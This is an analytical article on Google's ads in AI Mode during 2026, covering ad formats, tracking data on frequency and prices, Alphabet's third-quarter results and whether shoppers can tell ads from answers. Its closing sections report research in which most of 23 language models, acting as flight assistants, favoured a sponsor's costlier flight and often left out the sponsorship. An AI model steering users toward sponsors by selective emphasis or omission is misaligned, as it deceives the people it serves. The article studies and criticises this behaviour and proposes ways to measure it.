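On 25 May, five days after the event, Brodie Clark posted a screenshot of an ad among AI Mode's unpaid results. He called it Google's biggest step yet towards making money from AI Mode, because ads had previously appeared only at the end of a response. On 28 June his SERPalerts account reported the same format on desktop.

In late May, MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) described a similar listing among the recommendations in the middle of an answer. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukenas had documented the placement, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers*. Unlike Clark, MediaPost said the format wasn't new, but that observers believed they were seeing it more often.

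Both ads fit Google's description of a Highlighted Answer, which appears as an entry in a list of recommendations. But Search Engine Roundtable couldn't tell whether Clark's find was one of the May formats. Google already mixes ads into the unpaid results of ordinary Search, a practice it calls dynamic ad placement, and it may have extended this to AI Mode. An ordinary ad that Google has moved up into the list could look much like a Highlighted Answer.

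Two months after the event, the new formats were still in testing and not widely available, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Ads Rarely Match The Sources It Cites* (2026), published on 21 July. The two sightings in May are consistent with this, since Google could have been showing the ads to a small test group.

### How often ads ran over the summer

SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking ads in AI Mode, collected AI Mode results in the United States for 50,032 commercial keywords on 30 June, Search Engine Land reported. Text ads appeared for 29% of the keywords. The share for all searches is probably much lower, because SE Ranking had picked keywords likely to trigger text ads and spread them about evenly over 20 industries.

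The ads appeared more often on keywords with a higher cost per click. They showed on 24% of keywords below $2, about 32% of those between $2 and $10, and about 54% of those at $10 or more. This may be because higher bids clear Google's minimum scores more easily, or because valuable searches attract more advertisers. SE Ranking didn't publish enough detail to separate the two explanations.

Industries differed even more, from 72% of keywords about pets to 2% of those about healthcare. Google had only just begun to allow healthcare ads in AI Mode. It confirmed a US test of these ads on 2 June, according to PPC Land's *Google tests two shopping ad placements inside AI Mode results*.

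SE Ranking also compared the advertisers with the sources AI Mode cited for the same keywords. The sources included the advertiser's website only 11% of the time, and the exact page advertised about 2% of the time.

On 17 August Similarweb, another data company, put the share of "ad-eligible" AI Mode queries with ads at nearly 30%, PPC Land reported. Adthena had found ads on 5.8% of American AI Mode queries in the second quarter, but it was counting all the queries it tracked. The two figures would agree if about one query in five was eligible for ads, since 30% of 20% is 6%. The companies used different queries and months, though, so any match could be a coincidence.

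### The August carousels

On 31 August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* that AI Mode was showing Shopping ads within its responses in a carousel, a row of product cards. Clark, who found the carousel, wrote that this was happening "for the first time". He also found an ad for a single product within an answer, and a similar block of ads at the bottom.

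In the first of the two screenshots that PPC Land described, someone has searched for bed sheets. The answer begins with the difference between two weaves, percale and sateen. A sponsored carousel follows immediately, under a line introducing options in sateen, percale and bamboo. It has five products priced from $261.75 to $330, three of them from The Company Store. The answer then resumes with opinions from a magazine and a YouTube channel, and ends with questions about whether the person sleeps hot, which texture they prefer and how much they want to spend.

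The carousel therefore appears where a buying guide would recommend particular sheets, but before AI Mode has asked about the person's needs. Someone with a $100 budget sees five sets priced above $200 before AI Mode asks about price.

The second screenshot comes from a search for headphones. The answer contains an ad for Beats headphones from the online marketplace Temu at $134.63, with four AI-written bullet points about noise cancellation, battery life, connectivity and pairing. A line below states that AI responses about ads are generated independently.

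This ad is more likely to be one of the May formats than the ads seen in the spring. Google had said that both of its AI Mode formats would include an "independent AI explainer", and the bullet points with their disclaimer closely match that description. However, Google didn't comment on the ad, and the bullet points list general features that don't appear tailored to the person's question.

At the bottom of the same response, a second sponsored block offered the Beats Studio Pro from four shops, at prices from $198.99 to $348.72. Temu's cheaper headphones are probably a different model. Their bullet points mention Apple's W1 chip and 22 hours of battery life with noise cancellation on, which fit the older Beats Studio3. None of the four bullet points mentions the headphones' age, which a shopper would want to know. This is only one example, but it suggests that an explainer can describe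 a product's features accurately and still leave out its main drawback.

Google published no documentation for either placement and did not notify advertisers. PPC Land concluded that Google was probably testing both kinds of ad in different positions, since one screenshot shows the carousel inside the answer and the other shows it at the bottom. Earlier in August, Google's competitor OpenAI had introduced carousels of several products in ChatGPT, where each ad had previously shown only one product from one advertiser.

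### The September data on products and prices

On 3 September, Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items* reported on how products in AI Mode compare with those in ordinary search. The data came from Productrise, a company that sells a service for tracking unpaid product listings on Google. The data covers product listings in general and doesn't isolate the effect of ads.

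From 9 to 31 August, Productrise ran the same product searches in AI Mode and ordinary search on the same days in the United States and the United Kingdom. It collected more than 2 million listings from over 100,000 results pages and AI Mode responses. On the ordinary results page, it looked only at "Popular products", a carousel of unpaid listings. The searches were mainly for products that Productrise already monitors, so they are not a random sample of what people look for.

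When both services showed products, the carousel had 27.8 on average and AI Mode had 3.9, so a shop has far fewer chances to appear in AI Mode. On an average day, AI Mode showed 1.28% of the products that the carousel listed for the same searches.

The 1.28% makes the two services look more different than they are, because AI Mode shows so few products that it could match at most about 14% of a 27.8-product carousel. PPC Land's *AI Mode shows the same products 21.6% more expensive, Productrise finds* (2026) reports that when both services showed products, they had 0.94 products in common on average. That is about 3% of the products in the carousel but 24% of those in AI Mode. The 1.28% is lower than 3%, probably because it includes searches for which AI Mode showed no products.

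Productrise compared the first offer in each place for products that appeared in both. The sellers differed 49.6% of the time and the prices differed 38.1% of the time. When the prices differed, AI Mode's was higher 68.4% of the time. Across all the matched products, prices in AI Mode were 21.6% higher on average.

That average gives a poor idea of what a typical shopper would see. The table reconstructs it from Productrise's other figures.

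| First price in AI Mode | Share of matched products | Average difference | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the carousel | 61.9% | 0% | 0 points |
| Higher | 26.1% | +88.5% | +23.1 points |
| Lower | 12.0% | −11.9% | −1.4 points |
| All matched products | 100% | +21.6% | +21.6 points |

Most products had the same price in both places. The 21.6% comes almost entirely from the quarter of products that cost more in AI Mode, and a few extreme cases raised the average for that group. Productrise gives the example of a used item in the carousel matched with a new one in AI Mode. The median difference was only 22.2% among products that cost more in AI Mode and 7.8% among those that cost less. If every price difference had equaled its group's median, prices in AI Mode would have been about 5% higher overall.

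PPC Land noticed that Productrise wrote in one place that prices differed 38.1% of the time and in another that they agreed about 68% of the time, which would mean they differed only 32% of the time. Based on the table, the first figure is probably correct, because it gives the average of 21.6%, while the second would give about 18%.

Productrise also compared prices across all listings that had them, including products that appeared in only one of the two services. The median price was $149 in AI Mode and $100 in ordinary search. Because the two sets contain different products, the gap might mean only that AI Mode recommends better headphones or larger televisions.

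None of this shows that ads raise prices. Productrise tracks unpaid listings, and part of its data comes from the United Kingdom, where AI Mode had no ads in August, according to Froggatt. Comparing the price gap in the two countries could hint at the effect of ads, but the published averages combine both countries. The data also doesn't include clicks or purchases. Clark argued that the shop with the lowest price gets the click in the end, since a shopper who selects a product sees a panel with other sellers and their prices.

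Google made the same point about the panel when the news site Futurism asked about the findings. It said it hadn't verified them, and that AI Mode and ordinary search both take their products from the Shopping Graph. But a shared database doesn't explain why the first seller was different half the time. Productrise founder Hugo Huijer thinks a low price counts for less in AI Mode. If so, a shop could appear first without being the cheapest, but we can't tell from the data how Google chooses.

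### New countries and more tests in the autumn

Specialists kept finding variations of the ads. On 15 September, Schwartz (2026) described ads that looked like a normal AI Mode response with ordinary text links, under a "Sponsored" label (*Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). On 2 October he published a screenshot of what might be sitelinks, which are extra links in an ad to specific pages on the advertiser's site (*Google Ads Sitelinks In AI Mode*). Later that month, he reported that Google seemed to be mixing sponsored and unpaid products in one set of results (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*).

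These were all sightings, but on 28 October Google itself announced that it was expanding ads in AI Mode from the United States to ten more countries: Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom in the fourth quarter, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026).

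*Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) notes that the expansion to the first ten countries is in English. Google's December 2025 expansion of ads in AI Overviews was also in English. To reach most people in Brazil and Mexico, Google will need ads in Portuguese and Spanish. None of the thirteen countries is in the European Union, and Japan, where Google had left the timing open in May, isn't among them either.

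Google supported the expansion by claiming that click rates were "already similar between sponsored and organic product list items within AI Mode", but gave no figures. Schwartz pointed out that product listings are highly visual and asked how the text ads were doing, which Google's statement doesn't cover. The comparison also depends on position, since ads placed above the unpaid products could get the same click rate while interesting people less.

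In the same announcement, Google introduced multiturn ads in the United States. These appear under the answers to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about laptops and then tells AI Mode to narrow the list to models under $1,000. Google can now show ads after the second request too, by which point it knows the person's budget.

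Follow-up ads could greatly increase revenue per query. In the earlier example, an answer with one ad from advertiser A earned Google 9 cents. If a person asks four questions and only the first answer has an ad, Google earns 9 cents from the conversation, or 2.25 cents per query. If every answer had an ad that earned as much, Google would earn 36 cents, or 9 cents per query. The real gain would be smaller if people tire of the ads or if some follow-up questions have nothing to do with buying.

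Google's help page limits the ads to searches and conversations with "commercial relevance". Google has not explained how it decides this for a follow-up question. It might judge each question separately, or it might treat a conversation that began with shopping as commercial throughout. In the second case, someone who asks how to clean a laptop screen after comparing models might still see laptop ads.

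### A conversation about foldable phones

*Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 9 November, reports a test of the new ads. Schwartz had used AI Mode on the afternoon of 6 November and posted a screenshot and a video of the conversation. Rijo later described the screenshot in detail.

Schwartz first asked AI Mode which foldable phone to get. It listed five phones, including the Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 at $1,599.99 and the Apple iPhone Duo at $1,999, and compared them in a table. It then asked, among other things, whether he was using an iPhone or an Android phone.

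Below the answer was a "Sponsored" block that suggested he "might consider these related products". It contained four phones:

- a Motorola razr+ from 2025 at $599.99;
- a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold8 with 256GB of storage at $1,599.99;
- a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold8 Ultra at $2,099.99;
- a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold8 with 1TB of storage at $2,199.99.

Three of the four ads were from Samsung, and one was for a phone that AI Mode had already recommended at the same price. That ad gave Schwartz no new information, though it gave Samsung a second chance to get him to click. The fourth ad, from Motorola, was more informative because it showed a phone that was not in the answer and cost $1,000 less than the Fold 8.

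Schwartz replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether the Duo needed a case. AI Mode highly recommended one. It listed two of Apple's own, at $79 and $129, and named dbrand and Spigen as makers of tougher cases. A second "Sponsored" block then showed four more products. The first was a $45.99 vegan leather case from Vyrloom, a brand AI Mode hadn't mentioned in its answer.

The ads had moved from phones to cases along with the conversation. Schwartz's reply also answered AI Mode's question about his current phone. AI Mode asks such questions to improve its next answer, but the replies can also help Google choose ads. Someone who types "foldable phone" into ordinary Search doesn't usually include personal preferences, such as a love of iPhones.

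In January Dan Taylor spoke of waiting for a sign that a person was ready to buy. In this conversation Google showed ads under both the first and second answers. That doesn't necessarily contradict Taylor, because a person who asks which phone to get is much closer to a purchase than a new runner who wants a training plan. A better test of his principle would be a conversation that starts with advice and only later turns to products.

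Schwartz kept asking questions and saw more ads on what he called the third and fourth follow-up queries. He didn't publish those questions, so it isn't clear how relevant the ads were or how many products they showed.

The test shows that Google was running multiturn ads within ten days of announcing them. It was a single US conversation about expensive products. The "Sign in" button in the screenshot indicates that Schwartz was not signed in to a Google account, and a signed-in person might see different ads. On 19 November a news aggregator called the ads "fully operational in the U.S.", but Rijo notes that it was repeating Schwartz's report, so this isn't a second confirmation. Google hasn't published how often multiturn ads appear or how many people click them at each stage of a conversation.

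On 4 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* that AI Mode was showing up to four ads in its response to a single query. He wasn't sure this was new, and noted that ordinary search results have officially had room for four ads since 2016.

### Ads from local retailers

The search analyst Glenn Gabe posted screenshots of another kind of ad on 12 November, two weeks after Alphabet told investors it would bring ads to more AI Mode queries. The screenshots came from a conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. As with the bed sheets, the answer ended with questions for the shopper, here about sizes, widths and spikes.

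A sponsored block came directly after the questions. Its heading, a sentence in the assistant's voice, began "If you're exploring these walking models" and offered some options from local retailers (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). A shopper could easily read the heading as part of the answer.

| Shop | Price | Location on the card |
|---|---|---|
| DICK'S Sporting Goods | $139.99 | Fairless Hills |
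| Golf Galaxy | $89.98 | Langhorne |
| Golf Headquarters | $119.95 | None |
| Worldwide Golf Shops | $139.95 | None |

Both locations are in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The other two shops may also have been nearby, but their cards didn't show a location. Someone who wanted to try on a pair that afternoon could rely on only two of the four ads, although the heading described all four as local. If Gemini wrote the heading, it may have summed up the group without checking each shop. Or Google may have had locations for all four and displayed only two.

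Gabe found more ads behind the answer's source links. The links led to entries in Google's Shopping Graph, and clicking one opened a product panel with a "Sponsored Stores" section. A shopper who clicked a source to check the answer would therefore stay on Google and see more ads.

A second analyst counted four ad placements in one AI Mode response. A placement can hold several products, as the golf shoe block does, so the response may have contained more than four ads.

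Rijo warns against reading the screenshots as Google's reaction to its latest results. Gabe had first seen sponsored stores in a product panel in March. The local-retailer block may also have existed for some time before anyone posted a screenshot of it.

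## October 2026: Alphabet reports that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, the day Google announced ads in AI Mode for ten more countries. Revenue from "Search and other" rose 12% from a year earlier, to $63.35 billion. This growth was clearly slower than the 19% that Pichai (2026) reported for the first quarter in *Q1 2026 earnings call* and the 17% he reported in July for the second.

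According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said the number of queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years. An analyst on the earnings call asked why this wasn't speeding up revenue growth, and part of Philipp Schindler's answer was that AI Mode queries earn less than ordinary searches.

### Clicks and prices

Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4%. Together they give 1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12, which matches the 12% growth in revenue.

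According to the filing, clicks rose 11% in the first nine months of 2026 and cost per click rose 4%, the same increase as in the third quarter. Since clicks grew 8% in the third quarter, they must have grown about 12.5% in the first half. So nearly all of the slowdown was in the number of clicks, while cost per click kept rising at about the same rate.

Google didn't say how fast queries grew, only that the rate was the highest in five years. If queries grew more than 8%, people clicked on fewer ads per query than a year earlier. If they grew more than 12%, Google also earned less per query on average. Both declines are likely, given the analyst's question and Schindler's answer, but the published figures don't prove either.

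### What Schindler said

Schindler listed AI Mode last among the causes of Search's slower growth. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes his answer, which began with exchange rates, "the single largest driver of Search deceleration relative to Q2". When the dollar strengthens against the euro, Google receives fewer dollars for a click that costs a German advertiser the same number of euros.

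Retailers in Asia and the Pacific had also cut their advertising after the European Union ended its customs exemption for low-value imports. Spending by media and entertainment companies had returned to normal after the football World Cup lifted it in the second quarter. Finally, Schindler said people were using AI Mode much more, which held back revenue growth "because of the lower monetization" there.

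Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added that Search revenue growth had sped up in the second half of 2025, so the company was now comparing its results with those of a stronger quarter.

Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), which reprints a report from The Register, omits some of this and gives AI Mode as the only cause of the slowdown.

Schindler expected AI Mode to earn more over time, and pointed to the new countries and to multiturn ads, which let Google show ads on more AI Mode queries. He also told investors that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning that people ask them before they have decided what to buy. He said most are "incremental", or queries that people would not otherwise have made in Google Search.

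### How much of the slowdown was temporary

Forrester (2026) argues in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that every cause Google named will fade except AI Mode, which grows each quarter because Google is promoting it. Forrester runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and discloses that interest.

Search growth fell five percentage points between the second and third quarters. Rough estimates of how much each cause contributed exist for only two of the causes, and they don't show whether those causes will last.

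| Cause | Effect on Search growth | Likely to fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 1 to 2 points, by Forrester's estimate | Yes |
| Stronger quarter a year earlier | About 3 points, according to Ashkenazi | Yes, but not in the fourth quarter |
| Asia-Pacific retailers | Not published | Probably |
| End of the World Cup | Not published | Yes |
| AI Mode | Not published | Depends on the ads |

Forrester's estimate comes from Alphabet's total revenue, which the company also reports in "constant currency", as if exchange rates hadn't moved. In the second quarter, revenue grew 24%, or 23% in constant currency, so exchange rates added about a point. In the third, it grew 25% on both measures. Alphabet doesn't publish a constant-currency figure for Search alone. But exchange rates explain only one or two of the five points, unless Search is much more exposed to currencies than the rest of the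 company.

The click figures also cast doubt on exchange rates as the largest cause. Exchange rates change what a click is worth in dollars but have little effect on how many people click. A large currency effect should have slowed growth in the cost per click, but that growth stayed at 4%. Rounding could hide a slowdown of about a percentage point. Losing clicks bought by the Asian retailers could hide more, because sellers of cheap goods probably buy cheap clicks, and losing those would raise the average price.

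Some outside evidence supports the cause Ashkenazi gave. *Paid Search Absorbed Organic's Collapse* (Osmundson, 2026) reported in August that growth in Google search ad spending by clients of the advertising agency Tinuiti had already slowed in the second quarter, when they too faced tougher comparisons with 2025.

If the tougher comparison took three points off growth and exchange rates took off one or two, AI Mode explains almost none of the slowdown. But stock analysts knew the 2025 figures and could look up exchange rates, and they still expected Search revenue of $64.85 billion, according to Ehsan, which would have been growth of 14.6%. Actual growth was about 2.6 points lower. The Asian retailers and AI Mode were the causes that outsiders couldn't easily have foreseen, though forecasts also go wrong for ordinary reasons. On these figures, AI Mode could account for anything from almost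 none of the slowdown to about half.

### How searches can outgrow revenue

Invented numbers can show how more searching may bring in little more money. Suppose people make 1,000 ordinary searches in the first year, and Google earns 5 cents from each. A year later they make 900 ordinary searches, still at 5 cents each, and 300 searches in AI Mode at 2 cents each. The number of searches has risen 20%, but revenue has risen only 2%, from $50 to $51.

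| | Searches | Revenue per query | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First year:** ordinary search | 1,000 | 5 cents | $50 |
| **Second year:** ordinary search | 900 | 5 cents | $45 |
| **Second year:** AI Mode | 300 | 2 cents | $6 |
| **Second year:** total | 1,200 | 4.25 cents | $51 |

Searches rise 20% and revenue rises 2%. Of the 300 AI Mode searches, 100 replace ordinary ones. Google used to earn $5 from those and now earns $2, so it loses $3. The other 200 are new and add $4. Google earns $1 more overall, even though average revenue per search falls 15%.

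AI Mode can therefore explain why revenue grew more slowly than queries even if it didn't reduce Google's revenue. To slow revenue growth itself, it would have to take away more revenue than it adds, or add less than it did a quarter earlier. The analyst had asked about the gap between queries and revenue, but Schindler answered with reasons why revenue growth had slowed, so his remark about AI Mode could be about either the gap or the slowdown.

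His other claim, that most AI Mode queries are incremental, doesn't settle whether AI Mode adds to revenue. In the example, the 300 AI Mode searches earn $6 at 2 cents each, which makes up for the loss of up to 120 ordinary searches at 5 cents each. Those 120 are 40% of the 300, just as 2 cents is 40% of 5 cents. In general, AI Mode adds to revenue as long as the share of its searches that replace ordinary ones is smaller than its revenue per query as a share of ordinary search's. If 140 of the 300 were replacements, most would still be incremental, but total revenue would fall to $49.

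It is also unclear what counts as an incremental query. Someone who would once have made two ordinary searches for a laptop may now ask AI Mode four questions. If Google counts every question, it records two extra queries even though the person still wants only one laptop. Forrester also thinks the query figure needs closer examination.

The example also assumes that the searches people move to AI Mode used to earn 5 cents each, the same as the rest. Early research questions may have earned much less on an ordinary results page. A question that used to earn 1 cent and now earns 2 is a gain for Google, although it lowers AI Mode's average. Even if Google published both averages, comparing them would mix the effect of the format with the effect of the questions people ask there.

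### Too few ads or too few clicks

Google has not published AI Mode's revenue per query, and a low figure could have different causes. If AI Mode earns less mainly because it shows few ads, Google can add more. More ads will help much less if people don't click because they have already found what they wanted in the answer.

AI Mode had few ads. It had none outside the United States during the third quarter, so queries from other countries earned nothing directly. In the United States, Adthena had found ads on only 5.8% of the AI Mode queries it tracked in the second quarter, and multiturn ads didn't yet exist.

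This alone could account for a large gap. Suppose half of the 300 AI Mode searches in the example came from countries without ads. An average of 2 cents per search would then mean 4 cents in the United States and nothing elsewhere. If Google could earn 4 cents per search everywhere, AI Mode would bring in $12 instead of $6, and total revenue would rise 14% over the first year instead of 2%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because clicks are cheaper in many countries and the October expansion covered only ten countries.

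People have also taken to other Google formats before advertisers did. AdExchanger reported that on an earlier earnings call, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how viewing of YouTube's short videos compared with what they earned, and Schindler replied that viewing was still climbing fast. AI Overviews are a closer precedent, since Schindler said they were earning about as much as ordinary search by October 2025. But both formats differ from AI Mode, where a person can decide what to buy from the answer before reaching an ad. AI Overviews still have the usual ads around them, and an ad between two short videos doesn't have to compete with the videos to be useful.

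The slower growth in paid clicks fits this argument for a lasting loss, but it fits the other explanation equally well. If people move from pages with several ads to answers with none, paid clicks per query fall even if people are as willing to click as before. Comparing the click rate on ads in AI Mode with that on similar ads in ordinary search would distinguish between the two explanations, but Google has said only that sponsored and unpaid products within AI Mode get similar click rates.

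Strong growth in earlier quarters doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, and PPC Land quotes Schindler as saying on that quarter's call that queries were "at an all-time high" thanks partly to AI Mode. But AI Mode was much smaller then, and its queries had more than doubled every quarter up to May. If AI Mode reduced revenue growth by half a percentage point in the first quarter and its queries kept doubling, the reduction would have reached two points by the third.

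Advertisers moving their money elsewhere might also be a sign of a lasting loss. Ad buyers told Digiday that 10% to 30% of search budgets face new scrutiny (Rijo, 2026, *Google moves brand AI Overviews aside as buyers question search budgets*). Those budgets may not be cut, and through September advertisers were still paying 4% more per click than a year earlier. If large numbers of them had been leaving, the auctions would have been less competitive and prices would probably have weakened.

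AI Mode may also earn money that Google's accounts credit to ordinary search, when people research a purchase in AI Mode and later click an ad on an ordinary results page. In the example, part of the 5 cents would be due to AI Mode. Google could measure this effect by withholding AI Mode from a random group of users and comparing its revenue per user across all of Search with and without AI Mode. It has not published such a comparison.

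For now, the shortage of ads is the better-supported explanation, because it is documented and large. AI Mode may still earn less than ordinary search after Google adds more ads. The fourth quarter will be the first with ads in the new countries, though only for its last two months. The year-earlier comparison will be no easier, because search revenue grew 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, to $63.1 billion. Alphabet would need about $70.7 billion to repeat even 12% growth.

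### Why Alphabet's shares fell

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October to close at $283.82. It was their worst day since the company went public in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). The company lost about $482 billion in market value.

Search had missed analysts' forecasts by $1.5 billion. A one-quarter shortfall of that size can explain a loss more than 300 times as large only if investors took it as a sign of what was coming. Some did worry about that. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" at a time when the market fears that AI will eat into Google's main business (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

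But investors also learned that evening that Alphabet had earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected about $3.01. Huamani attributes 55 cents of the gap to losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Those losses came to $8.66 billion, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, and are the main reason net income fell 24%. Operating income, which excludes them, rose 30%. Adding back the 55 cents gives earnings of $2.67 a share, still well below the forecast.

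Alphabet was also spending more cash than it took in. Capital spending for the quarter was $51.4 billion, about two-thirds of it on servers and networking equipment, according to Slashdot. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $9.07 billion. Forrester notes that analysts had expected a shortfall of about $2.7 billion. Ashkenazi told investors that capital spending would "increase significantly" again in 2027, and the quarterly filing listed $924.4 billion of commitments to future purchases.

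There was good news too, since revenue from Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, had more than doubled. It evidently wasn't enough.

All this came out within a few hours, so it is unclear from the timing of the fall which item mattered most. Ehsan reports that the shares were already down almost 10% that evening. The items are also connected, because Search pays for much of the spending. Investors would probably mind less about waiting a few years for AI Mode ads to pay off if Alphabet had cash to spare, but its free cash flow is below zero, which makes slower growth in Search more worrying. Forrester thinks Google gave AI Mode too little attention in its explanation, but declines to say that investors sold because they rejected that explanation.

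### The missing AI Mode button

The day after the fall, Len Raleigh posted on X that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's search bar in a private Chrome window. Raleigh called it "just a test" and still had AI Mode on other machines and in other sessions.

Search Engine Roundtable covered the post on 3 November and said it couldn't reproduce the change. Rijo describes how later coverage presented the story with more certainty. The site's daily recap left out that caveat, NewsBytes reported the test as fact the next day, and an Android Authority headline linked it to the fall in the shares. All of these reports rely on Raleigh's single screenshot, and Google hasn't commented.

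The test, if it was real, removed only one way to open AI Mode. Google has been trying out such buttons and links since 2025, so the disappearance of one for one user is weak evidence of the company's plans. In the same week, Google was extending AI Mode's ads to more countries, which suggests it did not intend to abandon the product.

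## Whether people can tell the ads from the answer

To earn more from AI Mode, Google needs people to click the ads, which they may do because an ad is useful or because they mistake it for part of the answer. In October 2026, Google said that sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode had similar click rates. This is consistent with either explanation, since people who can't tell the two apart would also click both about equally often.

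### How an ad can pass for advice

A traveller who asks AI Mode for the best language apps will probably read every entry in the list as a recommendation, even a Highlighted Answer, which is an ad.

Ordinary search ads usually sound like the company that paid for them. The text Gemini writes for a Conversational Discovery ad can sound like the answer above it. The words around an ad can too, such as the heading over November's golf shoe ads.

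The traveller may miss the "Sponsored" label and assume that Gemini picked the app on merit, or they may see the label and still trust the description because it seems to come from Google's AI and not from the advertiser. A clearer label would help with the first mistake, but whether they make the second depends on what Gemini writes.

Google relies on three safeguards: the "Sponsored" label, the independent AI explainer, and the rule that Highlighted Answers must be relevant and of high quality. That rule spares the traveller an ad for car insurance but does little to help them recognise an ad for a language app, because the most relevant ads are also the easiest to mistake for recommendations.

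According to The Keyword, a trade site, the explainer also carries the "Sponsored" label. The label is accurate, since Google describes the explainer as "part of the ad". But a person who reads both "Sponsored" and "independent" has to work out which one to rely on when judging how far to trust the text.

### Whether the explainer can be independent

Even if advertisers have no say in the explainer, Google still earns money when someone clicks the ad.

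Newspapers handle a similar conflict by keeping their reviewers away from the people who sell ads. Google could have Gemini describe products without telling it which ones are advertised, but it hasn't said whether it does.

Even that would not be enough if Google tried several explainers and kept the one that got the most clicks. Suppose 3% of people click an ad for headphones when the explainer mentions that they are an old model, and 4% click when it doesn't. At $1.80 a click, 1,000 showings earn Google $54 with the first version and $72 with the second. Software that chooses text by revenue would leave out the drawback, even if no one intended it to.

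In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily language models start to favour a sponsor. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged, but did not require, them to prioritise certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsor's flight that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time.

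Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, recommended it 37% of the time. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Gemini 3 Pro brought up a sponsor's flight in 66% of trials with poorer users and 93% with wealthier ones. When it did, it left out the sponsorship 74% of the time with poorer users and 65% with wealthier ones, though it never hid the price. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights from any model. The models favoured sponsors by what they emphasised and left out, so checking the facts in an explainer would not reveal it.

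An explainer describes one product instead of choosing between two, and Google hasn't disclosed the instructions it gives Gemini. Telling a model to be fair doesn't guarantee that it will be. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended sponsors less often, but two OpenAI models mostly recommended them more often.

A better test is to compare what the system writes with and without the sponsorship. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence this way:

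influence = chance of recommending the product with the sponsorship − chance without it

If a language app would appear in 30% of Gemini's answers without advertising, and appears in 45% when its maker advertises, the influence of the advertising is 15 percentage points.

The same method works for explainers. Google could take 200 products with a known drawback and have Gemini write two short descriptions of each, one for an ad and one for an unpaid answer, using the same sources and word limit. If the unpaid descriptions mention the drawback for 80 products and the explainers mention it for only 20, the explainers aren't independent. If the explainers also mention it for about 80, that would be good evidence that they are independent, provided Google doesn't then choose among them by clicks.

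Outsiders can run only a rough version of this test. They can note which products appear in ads, ask AI Mode about the drawbacks of each, and check whether the explainers include those drawbacks. But they cannot make Gemini write the same text without the ad, so they would struggle to tell whether a drawback was left out because of bias or a lack of space.

### The "All products" test

In late October 2026 Sachin Patel posted screenshots of AI Mode results with the headings "Sponsored" and "All products" above a set of products. One screenshot had only the "All products" heading. Schwartz, who has covered Google's search ads for years, reported on the screenshots on 29 October and wrote that he wasn't sure whether the products under "All products" were ads.

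The heading "All products" could mean every product, including paid ones, or only the unpaid list after the ads. Google had used similar wording in the shopping panel that Glenn Gabe found in March, where "Sponsored stores" appeared above an unpaid list called "All stores". A shopper who remembered that panel would expect "All products" to be unpaid too.

A Google spokesperson confirmed to Schwartz that this was one of the company's experiments with ads in AI Mode. The spokesperson said that Shopping ads can appear in the same carousel as unpaid results, and that every sponsored listing is labeled "Sponsored", but didn't say which products in Patel's screenshots were ads.

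Schwartz's uncertainty is weak evidence about the public. He was looking at someone else's screenshots and couldn't click on anything, but unlike most shoppers, he was looking for ads.

Shoppers also have to check each product in a mixed carousel for a label, whereas a separate block of ads has one label for all of them and an edge that shows where they end. In the carousel, someone who sees "Sponsored" on the first product but not on the second may not think to check the fifth.

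### Experiments with ads in AI answers

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues describe an early experiment on whether people notice ads in a chatbot's replies. They gave 179 people everyday tasks, such as making a meal plan, without telling them the study was about advertising. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one that worked products into its sentences. For some of the second group, a "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad.

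Of the roughly 60 people who used the version with the label, 49% did not notice any ads. With a group that small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Hardly anyone clicked the label. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many thought the chatbot was just making suggestions. One wrote, "I couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not."

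Participants rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. When the ads were labeled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) adds that some participants said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

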